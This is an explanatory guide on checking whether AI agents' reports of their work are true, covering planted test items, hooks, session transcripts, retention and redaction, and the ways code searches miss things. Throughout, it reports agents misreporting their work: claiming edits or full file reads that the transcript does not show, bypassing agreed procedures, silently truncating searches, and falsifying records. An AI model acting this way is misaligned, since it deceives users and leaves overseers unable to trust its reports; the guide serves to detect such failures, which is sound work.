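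These studies measured cheating on tests, so the effect on research reports could be smaller. Allowing the agent to admit gaps also doesn't help with gaps it hasn't detected, as Kaynar and colleagues found with incomplete tool results.

### Planting items with known answers

A complete coverage file doesn't show how well the agent read. To test that, the team can add reads of `LEGACY_TIMEOUT` to a copy of the repository and see whether the agent reports them. The team might plant one obvious read, one that goes through `get_setting()`, one in a shell script, and one where the program builds the setting's name by joining two strings, which a simple text search would miss. For Job B, the team could alter a few statements so that their sources no longer support them.

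Smyth and colleagues wrote down each planted defect before running any agent, with every file and line needed to recognize it. They then made three checks:

- A model that received only the relevant files reported the defect.
- It did not report the defect once they had repaired it.
- Where the evidence spanned several files, it did not report the defect if any of those files was missing.

The first check rules out defects that are too obscure to find even in isolation. The others make it unlikely that the model is guessing or responding to something else. A small team can do the first two in a few minutes per item. It should also keep its list of planted defects outside the folder, and commit the changes or remove the version history, since a list of recent edits would reveal the planted lines. Afterward, it must discard the altered copy.

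A perfect score on a few planted items is weak evidence that the agent missed nothing else. If an agent finds each item independently with probability *r*, it finds all *k* of them with probability *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that finds only 80% of reads has a 33% chance of finding all five planted ones (0.8<sup>5</sup>) and an 11% chance of finding all ten if ten are planted. Even a perfect score on ten is weak evidence if the planted reads are easier to find than the real ones. A miss is more informative, and misses are common. Agents in OverclaimBench overlooked about a third of planted defects even when they had touched every file.

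### Why a written rule is not enough

An agent can agree to instructions and then ignore them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models instructions about how to carry out a task, and under the default framing none of them complied. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten trials. Removing the tools that let the models delegate work raised compliance to 75%. Newer models may well comply more often, but in this study limiting what the agents could do was more effective than instructions alone.

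*ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns written rules into executable checks, distinguishes two reasons an agent may break a rule. The agent may fail to attend to the rule, or it may put finishing the task or copying nearby code ahead of the rule.

In the literature-review system *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a conductor agent in Claude Code assigns the stages of a review to 15 specialized agents, each with written instructions. Before moving on, the conductor checks that each agent's output file exists and has the right form.

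In a review of AI methods for systematic reviews, the search agent was supposed to page through all the results of every query. Instead, it opened result pages with a web tool that truncated them, and for most queries to OpenAlex, a catalog of scholarly work, it kept only the first five or six records. It discarded off-topic records without logging them. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases, with a median length of 68 characters, instead of abstracts, and later agents screened and analyzed the papers using these paraphrases.

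PARIS still produced a manuscript of about 8,650 words. None of the papers it included covered removing duplicate records, although tools for that exist. Cruz and colleagues attribute the absence to the search, but a reader could easily have taken it for a gap in the field. The number of included papers was 114 in one agent's summary, 117 in its table, 125 in its decision log and 123 in the final data set. The agent that reviewed the manuscript caught none of these discrepancies.

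The conductor's checks passed because the files existed. Comparing the number of saved records with the database's reported total would probably have exposed the problem at the first query. Cruz and colleagues propose checking the length of the abstracts and moving retrieval into ordinary code that fetches every page and logs every record.

In their other case study, on chatbots in higher education, the conductor recounted papers from the decision logs at every step, and the counts stayed consistent across the screening files. That run also used a stronger model, so the recounting may not be the only reason. However, its instructions conflicted, with one calling for about 200 papers and another for every page of results. The search agent took only the first page of each query, and just one of the 79 papers initially accepted dated from before 2023. A second, targeted search raised the number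 of pre-2023 papers to 19. It is worth checking a brief for conflicting instructions before sending it.

The team can enforce some rules with hooks. *YUL* (2026) describes these as commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the agent's loop and that can block a tool call. Anthropic calls the instructions in a project's CLAUDE.md file "advisory", whereas a hook runs every time. The team could set a hook to run `check_reads.py` whenever the agent tries to finish. The script would check that `coverage.csv` has the same 400 names as `files.txt`, that every quoted line matches the repository, and that the counts agree.

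Claude Code ends the turn anyway after a hook has blocked it eight times in a row, so the team must still look at the last result. The script also cannot check whether "read in full" is true. An agent could satisfy it by filling in 400 rows after opening 50 files, so the coverage check has to use the transcript. Some rules, such as "be thorough", leave nothing to test, whereas "save every search" produces a file. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that even instructions of the same kind differ sharply in whether they can be verified.

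### Criteria for an analysis

In data analysis, the right answer may be unknown in advance. The Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents* suggests using invariants, which are facts that must hold whatever the answer turns out to be. For instance, the data's documentation may imply that the output should contain a certain number of sequences with no more than a certain number of mutations each. The program should test these conditions and stop if one fails. Agents tend instead to write code that suppresses errors and substitutes default values, so the group's standing instructions forbid silent fallbacks.

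The group also writes a short, readable program for a small part of the data, checks it carefully by hand, and requires the full pipeline to give the same results on that part. A slow version that is obviously correct can be used to test a fast but complicated calculation. In the running example, a team member could go through ten files and list their reads before seeing the agent's answer.

Four attempts at autonomous machine-learning research show what happens when such criteria are missing. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used agents to generate ideas, plan experiments and judge the results, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper showing that its original idea did not work, which a conference for AI-written research accepted. The two researchers identified six recurring failures:

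| Failure | Example | Countermeasure they used or recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on familiar tools | The agent kept returning to an unmaintained software library despite instructions | Supply current documentation when coding starts |
| Drifting from the plan | When training was too slow, the agent replaced the method under test with a simpler one | Write and test the code before running the experiment |
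| Forgetting earlier decisions | The agent made up new settings instead of using the planned ones | Keep settings in one file and cite it in every prompt |
| Declaring success | Agents judged experiments by their own summaries and ignored obvious failures | Judge from raw logs and data |
| Lacking specialist knowledge | The agent tested an idea against a baseline that performed 95% below its established level | Verify every stage |
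| Poor experimental judgment | One test was so easy that both methods scored perfectly | Prepare several hypotheses |

The countermeasures did not always work. Even with the right documentation, the agent would blame the new library for an unrelated error and go back to the old one. Trehan and Chopra did not test the countermeasures under controlled conditions and used models from 2025. Still, several of these failures would have been easy to catch with a criterion set in advance. The instruction "make no comparison until the baseline comes within 10% of its published score" would have stopped one experiment early, and "if training is too slow, stop and report it" forbids the substitution made in another.

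### Trying to refute the finding

An analysis can meet all its criteria and still depend on one arbitrary choice. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed this with US health survey data. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no link. Both agents had to make defensible choices and log them.

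The first agent reported that symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068; p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for each 1 nmol/L (−0.0050 to +0.0060; p = 0.855) and said it found no evidence of a link.

The agents used different units, which makes their results seem to conflict more than they do. Per 10 nmol/L, the second result is +0.005 (interval −0.050 to +0.060). That interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first. The prompts also steered the agents toward different methods, with the second told to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for little besides age and sex. Still, the example shows that a reader who saw only one report could come away with either conclusion, and that logging every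 choice does not prevent this.

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should focus on looking for ways a claim could fail, and that a result is incomplete without the best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily. POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025), already uses existing data to run a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis, and it combines the evidence while limiting the false positive rate. In a comparison, it performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time.

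People still need time to read the results. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the reviewer's brief should define what would count as a refutation. If two explanations fit the same survey data equally well, reanalysis cannot separate them. Only a new measurement or trial can, and that requires laboratory time, materials or participants. Fa and Culjak do not quantify these resources, but they expect automated laboratories eventually to let agents run such experiments themselves.

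Testing whether the list of reads of the deprecated setting is complete takes little effort. The team can change a copy of the program so that it records every read of `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`, then run the tests. If any recorded read is missing from `reads.csv`, the list is incomplete. If none is missing, the list has been checked only for the code that the tests ran.

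## Keeping the transcript, and what it can show

A good brief asks for a coverage file and saved searches, but the agent writes these itself, so someone has to compare them with the transcript. Claude Code deletes transcripts on a user's machine after 30 days by default, which may be before anyone questions the result.

### What a session file contains

Claude Code and Codex save transcripts in JSONL, a plain-text format with one record per line. According to Anthropic, a line in a Claude Code file can be a message, a tool call or its result, a request that the harness sent to the model, or metadata. An unofficial guide, *Claude Code Transcript Format*, lists what every line contains, including the time, the working folder, the version of Claude Code and the ID of the preceding message. Each tool result also has the ID of the call that produced it and a flag for errors. Codex logs have a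 similar structure. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a conversation as a series of turns, each containing items such as messages, commands and file changes.

Tool results are the most useful part of the transcript for a checker because they contain the text that the model received. If the agent opened a file on Monday and a colleague edited it on Tuesday, the transcript still has Monday's text. Including this text also makes transcripts long. tmy.se's *Sharing Claude Code Sessions* calls them unwieldy because they include the full contents of files that Claude Code reads. Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of them by October.

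A sample session in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* happens to show how a transcript can expose a false claim. A user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude calls a tool to read the test file, then replies that the test relied on an outdated expiry time and says "I've updated it", but the sample contains no call that edits the file. Anthropic probably shortened the example, but the same gap in a real session would be a good reason to check whether the test file had changed.

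### Where the files are and how long they last

The table shows the defaults for Claude Code, where `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Record | Location | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Main session | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session-id>.jsonl` | 30 days |
| Each subagent | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session-id>/subagents/agent-<id>.jsonl` | 30 days |
| Session started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop apps | User's machine | No age limit |
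| Copy for business customers, through the Compliance API | Anthropic's servers | 6 years |

The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` changes the 30-day limit. Willison recommends 99999, which postpones deletion by about 274 years.

Subagent files are easy to overlook. Anthropic says that a subagent's detailed output stays in its own context, and only a summary returns to the main conversation. By default, subagents can also start their own subagents, up to three layers deep. Someone who archives only the main file therefore saves the summaries without the evidence behind them. Pearce found in *Inside the subagent trace file* that a subagent's file has almost the same structure as a main session, so a checker can read both the same way.

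The agent's temporary files can disappear too. In some sessions, Claude Code gives the model a scratchpad, a temporary folder for drafts, helper scripts and intermediate results. Anthropic warns that the operating system may clear this folder, for example when the computer restarts. If a script in the scratchpad produced a number in the report, the user should ask the agent to move that script into the project.

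Codex also saves transcripts by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Rollout Files*, reports that session files are stored in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions` and that running Codex with `--ephemeral` writes no session file. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, users can also switch off local history or limit the size of the history file, in which case Codex drops the oldest entries first. These settings are worth checking before starting work that someone will need to verify.

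### Why the agent should not keep the record

Massey (2025), in *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, describes trying to make the agent keep its own transcript. He wanted complete records of long sessions to review and to show others, so he added detailed instructions to the standing instructions that Claude Code reads. Claude sometimes failed to write the transcript, and sometimes wrote a summary and called it a transcript. Revising the instructions did not solve the problem. Massey then learned from a web search that Claude Code had already been saving full transcripts. The agent had not told him this, although he had asked it repeatedly.

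This is one person's experience with a 2025 model, and a newer model might follow the instructions better. But a transcript written by the agent would still be a second report, with all the weaknesses of the first. Researchers have also found agents falsifying parts of their records. A team should therefore rely on the harness's log and copy it to storage the agent cannot change.

### Anthropic's server-side copy

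Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve a second record, which does not depend on the user's machine, through the Compliance API. This interface lets an organization's reviewers see how its staff use Claude. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) reports that Claude Code sessions were added on August 11, 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* presented the feature as a beta for audits and legal searches, and its *Compliance API FAQ* now describes it as stable for Claude Code.

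Anthropic records each conversation as the requests reach its servers, so nobody has to install anything or remember to save a file. The session record includes a verified user ID. If the user's software supplies earlier replies from Claude as history, the record also marks any that Anthropic cannot match to a response it captured. This gives reviewers some protection against an altered conversation.

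The copy is less complete than the local file in ways that matter for research:

- It cuts each tool input, and each piece of text in a tool result, to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,700 words of English. Reviewers can raise the limit to about a megabyte.
- It replaces images and PDFs with placeholders.
- It keeps the queries that Claude sent to a web search tool, but can leave out the results.
- It never includes the model's reasoning or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with each request.

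If an agent checked 60 papers by searching the web and opening PDFs, this record might show that it looked for each paper but not what it read. Job B required saved copies of the sources, which would show what the agent read.

The Compliance API does not cover Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, go through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or use a key from Anthropic's developer console. It also excludes sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. The absence of a recorded session is therefore not evidence that nobody used Claude.

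### Saving and sharing transcripts

The simplest way to keep a Claude Code session is the `/export` command, which saves the messages and tool outputs as readable text. A team can also set a hook that automatically archives the transcript whenever a session ends. Anthropic warns that the format of the original session files changes between versions and that programs that read them may stop working, so it makes sense to keep a readable copy alongside the original.

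*A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) introduced claude-code-transcripts, a free tool that turns session files into web pages. The tool creates an index of the session and splits the full record over several pages; one long session filled 12. According to its PyPI page, it can include the original session file with the pages, or upload the pages to GitHub's Gist service and return a shareable link.

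Willison also links many of the tool's commits (saved sets of changes) to the transcripts of the sessions that produced them. Someone who finds a puzzling line of code can trace it to a commit and then to the conversation in which the agent wrote it. Another tool, Entire, links session logs to commits automatically. The same method can work for research, even when the task changed no code, if the user commits the agent's report.

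Staff at Will Larson's company can add their Claude sessions to an internal archive. *Sharing Claude transcripts* describes its three parts: an index, pages made with Willison's tool that open only with a company login, and a command on every laptop for adding a chosen session. The archive took an hour or two to build. Larson wanted to see how the most advanced users work with Claude, and asks them to share their sessions. A voluntary archive suits teaching but is not enough for an audit, because the session an auditor needs may never have been added.

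Researchers may want to deposit transcripts with the data and code for a paper. Peer review can easily take longer than 30 days, so they should set up an archive before the analysis begins. They should also ask the journal or repository which formats it accepts. A useful deposit would include the main and subagent transcript files, a readable copy of them, the scripts, the agent's report, and the model and harness versions.

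### Removing private data

A transcript can contain far more private information than the report. Anthropic explains that anything passing through a tool is saved in a plain, unencrypted file. If the agent opens a file of passwords or runs a command that prints an access key, the transcript will contain the passwords or the key. It will also contain any interview with a research participant that the agent reads, even if the report gives only an average.

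Anthropic suggests reducing this risk by keeping transcripts for a shorter time, turning them off, or blocking the agent from reading credential files. The first two remove evidence that a checker may need. A safer compromise for research is to block access to files that the task does not require, move the transcript to restricted storage soon after the session, and let Claude Code delete the local copy. Participants' data also reaches Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says its standard retention period is 30 days for business users and five years for individual users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Researchers should check whether their participants' consent allows this.

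A person has to read a transcript before publishing it, because a program that redacts keys won't remove a participant's name or a confidential plan. When a user agrees to send Anthropic a transcript as feedback, for example, the software removes known patterns of keys and tokens, but Anthropic states that it uploads source code and file contents unchanged.

Redaction can also remove the passage that supports a claim. Whoever redacts a transcript should mark every deletion and keep the original where an authorized reviewer can see it. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the original, a short code that changes if the file changes, would let the reviewer confirm later that nobody has altered it.

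### What a transcript can settle

Suppose a researcher reports that commutes in a city fell by four minutes, and a reader later discovers that the figure leaves out part-time workers. Without a transcript, the researcher may not know whether the request excluded them, the data lacked them, or the agent dropped them. The transcript could show that the request was for "all workers", that the agent opened a codebook describing both groups, and that its script then kept only full-time workers, though nobody had asked it to. The researcher could then correct that line and rerun the script instead of starting over.

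Willison similarly values his transcripts because they record what he asked for, what Claude suggested, what he decided, and how Claude justified its choices. The most important choices to find are probably those nobody requested, because the SWE-chat sessions showed that agents rarely ask before making them.

A transcript can also show the stage at which an error occurred. In the PARIS literature review, for example, records went missing during the initial search. Rereading the papers that reached the later stages would never have revealed which records were missing.

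The label "user" covers more than the messages a person typed, so working out who asked for what takes some care. In Anthropic's sample session, the contents of the test file appear under that label because the harness returns tool results to the model as user messages. The Compliance API also shows project instruction files as ordinary user content, so a "user" message may be a standing instruction that a colleague wrote months ago. If two people resume the same Claude Code session in separate terminals, their messages are mixed together in one transcript.

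### How to read a long transcript

Reading from the first line to the last is slow, because much of the text is the contents of files. It is quicker to note the report's main claims and then go through the transcript in this order:

1. **Request.** Read everything the person typed, including later corrections, and any standing instructions. Check whether the agent dropped part of the request or changed its meaning.
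2. **Scope of the tool calls.** List the files, folders, websites and search terms, and note any subagents. Compare the list with the request before reading the results in detail.
3. **Errors and retries.** Search for failed calls and read what the agent did next. It may have fixed the problem, switched to another method or simply moved on. Incomplete results may not count as errors, so look as well for output that ends abruptly or contains a suspiciously round number of records.
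4. **Last check before the report.** Find the final test, count or calculation, and see whether the agent changed anything afterward. If it edited a script after the last run, the number in the report may have come from the old version.

After that, the reader can find the tool result behind each of the most important claims. For a claim that all tests passed, this means finding the command, confirming that it ran the right tests, and reading its output.

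Instead of reading the whole transcript, a user can ask the agent what happened. Claude Code lets users resume a session and request a summary, and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool answers questions about past sessions. The answer can help a reader find the right part of a long transcript, but it is also written by a model and needs the same checking. Programs can count some things in a transcript more reliably.

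### Checking "I read all 40 files"

In an invented case, a user gives an agent a list of 40 files to review, and the agent reports, "I read all 40 files." The user searches the transcript for calls to the file-reading tool and finds 38. Two failed and five reopened files the agent had already read, so the calls opened 31 distinct files.

The claim could still be true, since an agent can also read files through other commands or through subagents. This agent started no subagents, so the user searches the rest of the main transcript for the other nine files:

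| How the contents reached the agent | Files |
|---|---|
| File-reading tool | 31 |
| Shell command that printed the whole file | 2 |
| Search results that showed a few matching lines | 3 |
| Not at all; only the filename appeared in a folder listing | 4 |

The two files in the second row are the ones the reading tool had failed to open, so the agent's retry worked. The agent read at most 33 files in full, so its claim to have read all 40 is overstated.

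The agent touched 36 files by the lenient standard that Smyth and colleagues used in OverclaimBench, which includes the three that appeared only in search results. But this user wanted every file read, so those three still need to be read. The user should also check that the tool returned all of each of the other 33 files, since it may have shown only the first part of a long one.

A file that appears under both a short path and a full path should count once. Two files called `config.json` in different folders should count as two.

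If the agent had used a subagent, the missing reads might be in the subagent's transcript. If that transcript no longer existed, the user could neither verify the claim nor call it false. In the actual case, the next step is to read the seven remaining files and check whether they change the findings.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript is better evidence of what the agent did than of why. It may contain only part of the model's reasoning, or none. Codex has settings that hide reasoning or turn off summaries of it, and OpenAI notes that some models never provide their raw reasoning. Any reasoning shown may also be misleading. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) on models whose written explanations left out what had driven their answers.

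In a long session, the harness can replace earlier messages with a summary to free up space in the context window, a process called compaction. A reader can usually still find the original messages in the session file, but the model continues from the summary. An agent might read a file carefully in the first hour and write its report in the third, after compaction has reduced the file's contents to a single sentence in its context. The transcript would support the agent's claim that it read the file, but the details in the report could be wrong.

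A transcript records commands and their printed output, but not everything that happened while they ran. If an agent runs a script on a folder of 1,000 survey files and the script prints one average, the transcript may contain only the command and the average. It won't show that the script skipped 80 files because their names ended in `.CSV` instead of `.csv`. Finding that error requires the script and the data as well as the transcript.

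A complete and accurate transcript can still record a wrong method. In the search for `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`, the transcript might show that the agent searched all 400 files for that name, read every match and reported them correctly. The search would still miss any code that builds the name at runtime before reading the value, and nothing in the transcript would look wrong.

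## Checking a search of a repository

After searching a repository for a setting, an agent might report that `worker.py` reads it, that it has found every place that reads it, or that nothing reads it anymore. A reader can confirm the first claim by opening `worker.py`. The other two also depend on everything the search did not return.

### How a search can miss things

An agent usually begins with a text search, which returns the files or lines that contain a given string. It may also list the files in a folder, open some of them, or ask a subagent to look. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives these defaults for Claude Code:

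| Action | What the model receives | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search file contents (Grep) | Names of matching files, without the lines; the search skips files that `.gitignore` excludes from version control | Matches in local settings or generated code; whether a match is code or a comment |
| Find files by name (Glob) | Up to 100 files | Every file after the hundredth |
| Open a file (Read) | The whole file, or only its first page if it is too long | The rest of a long file |
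| Run a shell command | Up to about 30,000 characters; beyond that, a short preview and the location of the saved output | Matches after the preview |
| Start a subagent | The subagent's final text | Its searches, and anything its summary leaves out |

Claude Code includes a notice in the tool's output when it shortens a file listing or returns only part of a file. A checker can search the transcript for these notices and see whether the agent then requested the rest. Anthropic describes no such notice for ignored files. Glob does list them, so an agent can see a file's name and then run a content search that skips it. In 2025 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described a similar problem in *Inconsistent results from the grep_search tool*. He had downloaded other projects into an ignored folder so that the agent could study them, but its searches skipped the folder.

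The defaults also depend on how someone installed Claude Code. In April 2026 Anthropic replaced Grep and Glob in the native macOS and Linux builds with the search programs ugrep and bfs, which the agent runs as shell commands. Users can restore the original tools by naming them in the `--tools` option. According to the Debian manual, ugrep skips hidden files and folders in a recursive search by default, although Claude Code may run it with other settings. Hidden folders such as `.github` often contain the scripts that build and test a program, and those scripts could well read `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`.

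A search that covers every file still finds only the text it looks for. Searching for `get_setting("LEGACY_TIMEOUT")` would miss all of these:

- `get_setting("LEGACY_" + kind)`, where `kind` is "TIMEOUT" when the program runs.
- The same call split over two lines, because Grep matches within a single line by default.
- `legacy-timeout` in a configuration file that another part of the program converts to the usual name.
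- A function called `old_wait()` that reads the setting and passes its value to a dozen other files. A search would find the function if it looked for the bare name, but not the files that depend on it.

The search also covers only the version of the files on disk. If the agent searches the main branch while customers run last year's release, its answer may be correct for the main branch but wrong for the release. The commit ID, a code for one version of the repository, shows which version the agent searched, provided the files had no uncommitted changes.

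A subagent's summary can also omit an important detail. If the summary lists "nine reads, all in the worker module" but leaves out that one of them runs only on Windows, the main agent cannot report that exception.

Sometimes a search finds nothing because the search tool is broken. A Cursor user reported in *Agent's Grep/Glob tools silently return zero results inside any Cursor-managed Worktree* that every search in a worktree, a separate working copy of a repository, came back empty without an error message. Subagents' searches failed the same way, but opening the files and searching them from the shell both worked. Cursor confirmed the bug. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code answered an invalid search pattern with "No files found", even when the text was there. Invalid patterns are easy to write. For example, `get_setting(` is invalid because its bracket is unmatched.

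### When agents stop too early

An agent with working tools can still stop before it has searched everywhere it should. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied this in web search agents, using 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three conditions. For each condition, an evaluator model tracked what evidence the agent had found and whether the agent believed the condition was met. An answer was "underverified" if the agent gave it while the evidence for any condition was missing or negative.

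The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified, meaning that it had not checked every condition. About 19% of its answers were both correct and underverified. Among the other agents, the rate of underverified answers was as high as 94.9%.

Ko and colleagues identified four patterns, and each has a likely counterpart in code search:

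| Pattern | What the agent does | Possible example in a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Treats a condition as met without evidence | Says the tests do not read the setting, without searching them |
| Overlooked refutation | Ignores contrary evidence that it found | Omits a shell script that appeared in its own search results |
| Stagnation | Repeats searches that add nothing, then answers | Searches the same folder for the same name again and again |
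| Premature exit | Never addresses one of the conditions | Never looks at the configuration files |

They then gave agents a running list of which conditions the evidence had settled. With the list, an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave fewer underverified answers (49.8%, down from 76.3%), and its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching without the list reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the list reduced underverified answers only from 52.1% to 51.4%. A list of what remains unchecked therefore seems more useful than an instruction to be thorough, though not for every agent.

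These results come from web questions and mostly small or older models, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude Code or Codex stops early in a repository. Newer models do stop early on other tasks. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer their choices. On its hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times by buying an acceptable but inferior product, and every time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handled long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions.

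Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source that kept failing and told them how many actions they had. When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and were no more successful. A long search is therefore no better evidence of completeness than a short one. To judge completeness, a reviewer needs a transcript that shows which folders, file types and forms of the name the agent covered.

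### How much of the relevant code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures whether agents find the code they need to fix a reported bug or add a feature. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. Developers started from the known fix for each task, traced the code someone would need to read, and removed anything unnecessary. To test a selection, they gave it to a model such as GPT-5 with no other code and checked whether any of several attempted fixes passed the project's tests. If none did, other developers made at most two new selections before agreeing on a final one.

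The benchmark records each piece of code that an agent inspects and compares it with the developers' selection. Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved code that was needed. Four models using the same simple harness had these results on a 500-task subset:

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Usage drop |
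|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 43% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 44% |

In *ContextBench*, even the best model missed more than a quarter of the needed files. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved 59% of the needed files but only 31% of the needed lines, so a list of opened files would have greatly overstated how much it had read. *ContextBench* attributes many failed fixes to the "usage drop", the gap between the relevant code an agent inspected and the code it used. A transcript can therefore show that an agent read the decisive lines even though its answer doesn't use them.

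More elaborate search systems did not reliably help. With GPT-5, a harness with only basic shell commands retrieved 68% of the needed files, and four more complex systems retrieved 61% to 73%. All these models date from 2025, and the tasks involved changing code rather than answering questions about it.

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) later found similar gaps in newer models, using 287 tasks such as finding the cause of a failed test or the other files needed to act on a reviewer's comment. Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 never touched any of the needed files in 27–29% of tasks, and a smaller model in another harness missed them all in 35%. The benchmark may not list every useful file, so an agent that missed all the listed ones may still have found something useful. An agent that found the right file could still miss the relevant passage, since the median needed file had 515 lines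 and the passage typically took up 27.

Several 2026 benchmarks are closer to the work described here because they ask agents questions about a repository. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in Claude Code on 500 questions from developers' public discussions of 50 projects. A model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the reply the developers had accepted, with nine points for facts and one for clarity. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks most often, but for only 27.5% of its answers.

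GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the points for clarity and 60.3% of the points for facts. All 20 models scored higher for clarity than for facts, so a clear explanation is poor evidence that the facts are right or complete. The facts score does not separate false statements from missing ones, and an answer can lose points for omitting a detail its reader didn't need. Current models would probably do better, although progress was uneven and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

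An agent may also answer from memory, so what it says about a popular library may be correct for an old version but wrong for the one in the folder. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested two models on 1,318 developer questions about 134 Java projects and found that they did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) therefore uses less-studied repositories and questions that require the agent to find and cite specific code.

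### "It is here"

To check that something is in the repository, open the cited line and read around it:

1. Open the file at the commit the agent searched. If the line does not match the quotation, find out whether the agent used another version or made up the reference.
2. Read the whole function, not only the line. It may be an example, or the code may discard the value immediately.
3. Find out what calls the function. Code that nothing runs can match a search perfectly.
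4. If the name has more than one definition, check which one this code uses.

Suppose the agent reports that the worker process waits for `LEGACY_TIMEOUT` seconds, citing line 88 of `worker.py`:

```python
88    wait = get_setting("LEGACY_TIMEOUT")
89    if config.version >= 2:
90        wait = config.new_timeout
```

Line 88 does read the setting, so it belongs in the team's list, but the statement about waiting is false for any configuration at version 2 or later. Someone who opened only the cited line would have accepted both claims.

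An explanation of how a feature works usually contains several claims like these. Most answers in *RepoProbe* were partly right, which is a good reason to separate the claims and ask for a file and line for each. If the agent can't cite a line for a claim, that claim may be a guess.

### "These are all of them"

A list can be incomplete even if every entry is correct. Checking it takes a coverage check and a second search that works differently:

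1. Confirm the scope and version. The list in `files.txt` contains only tracked files, so decide whether ignored files, generated code and other repositories matter too.
2. Compare the transcripts, including those of subagents, with `files.txt`. Note any file that the agent neither searched nor opened, and any output that the harness cut short.
3. Open each reported place and remove duplicates and false matches.
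4. Run a second search by another route, without showing that agent the first list.
5. For each place that only one search found, work out why the other missed it. Then look for more places with the same feature.

One way to check a search for the name `LEGACY_TIMEOUT` is to list every call to `get_setting()` and work out which names each call can receive. Claude Code can also use a language server, a program that analyzes code and finds references to a function or variable, but only after the user installs a plugin for the language. A third option is the instrumented test run suggested for this repository, which records reads however the program builds the name.

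Step 5 often matters more than the number of extra places found. For example, if the second search adds seven reads and five of them use `old_wait()`, the team should check every call to that function and look for other functions that pass on the setting.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many places both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

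Suppose that after the team removes false matches, one search has found 40 reads of `LEGACY_TIMEOUT` and the other has found 35, with 28 in both lists:

| | Found by search B | Missed by search B |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by search A** | 28 | 12 |
| **Missed by search A** | 7 | ? |

Together they found 28 + 12 + 7 = 47 places. Search B found 28 of search A's 40, or 70%. If B found the same share of all the places, its 35 would be 70% of the total, which gives 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50. The general formula is:

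estimated total = (places found by A × places found by B) ÷ places found by both = 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

About three places would therefore be missing from both lists. Because the numbers are so small, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 from chance alone, so a true total of 54 would not be surprising.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so a place A missed is no harder for B to find than any other. Two runs of one model break this assumption. They are likely to try similar search terms, and in the same harness they skip the same ignored files. If both received the same brief, they may misinterpret it in the same way. The searches then overlap more than independent ones would, so the estimate is too low.

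Suppose the repository has 70 reads, and 20 of them build the name at runtime in a way that neither search can detect. The two lists could still contain 40 and 35 places, with 28 in common. The formula would again give 50, but 23 places would be missing from both lists instead of three.

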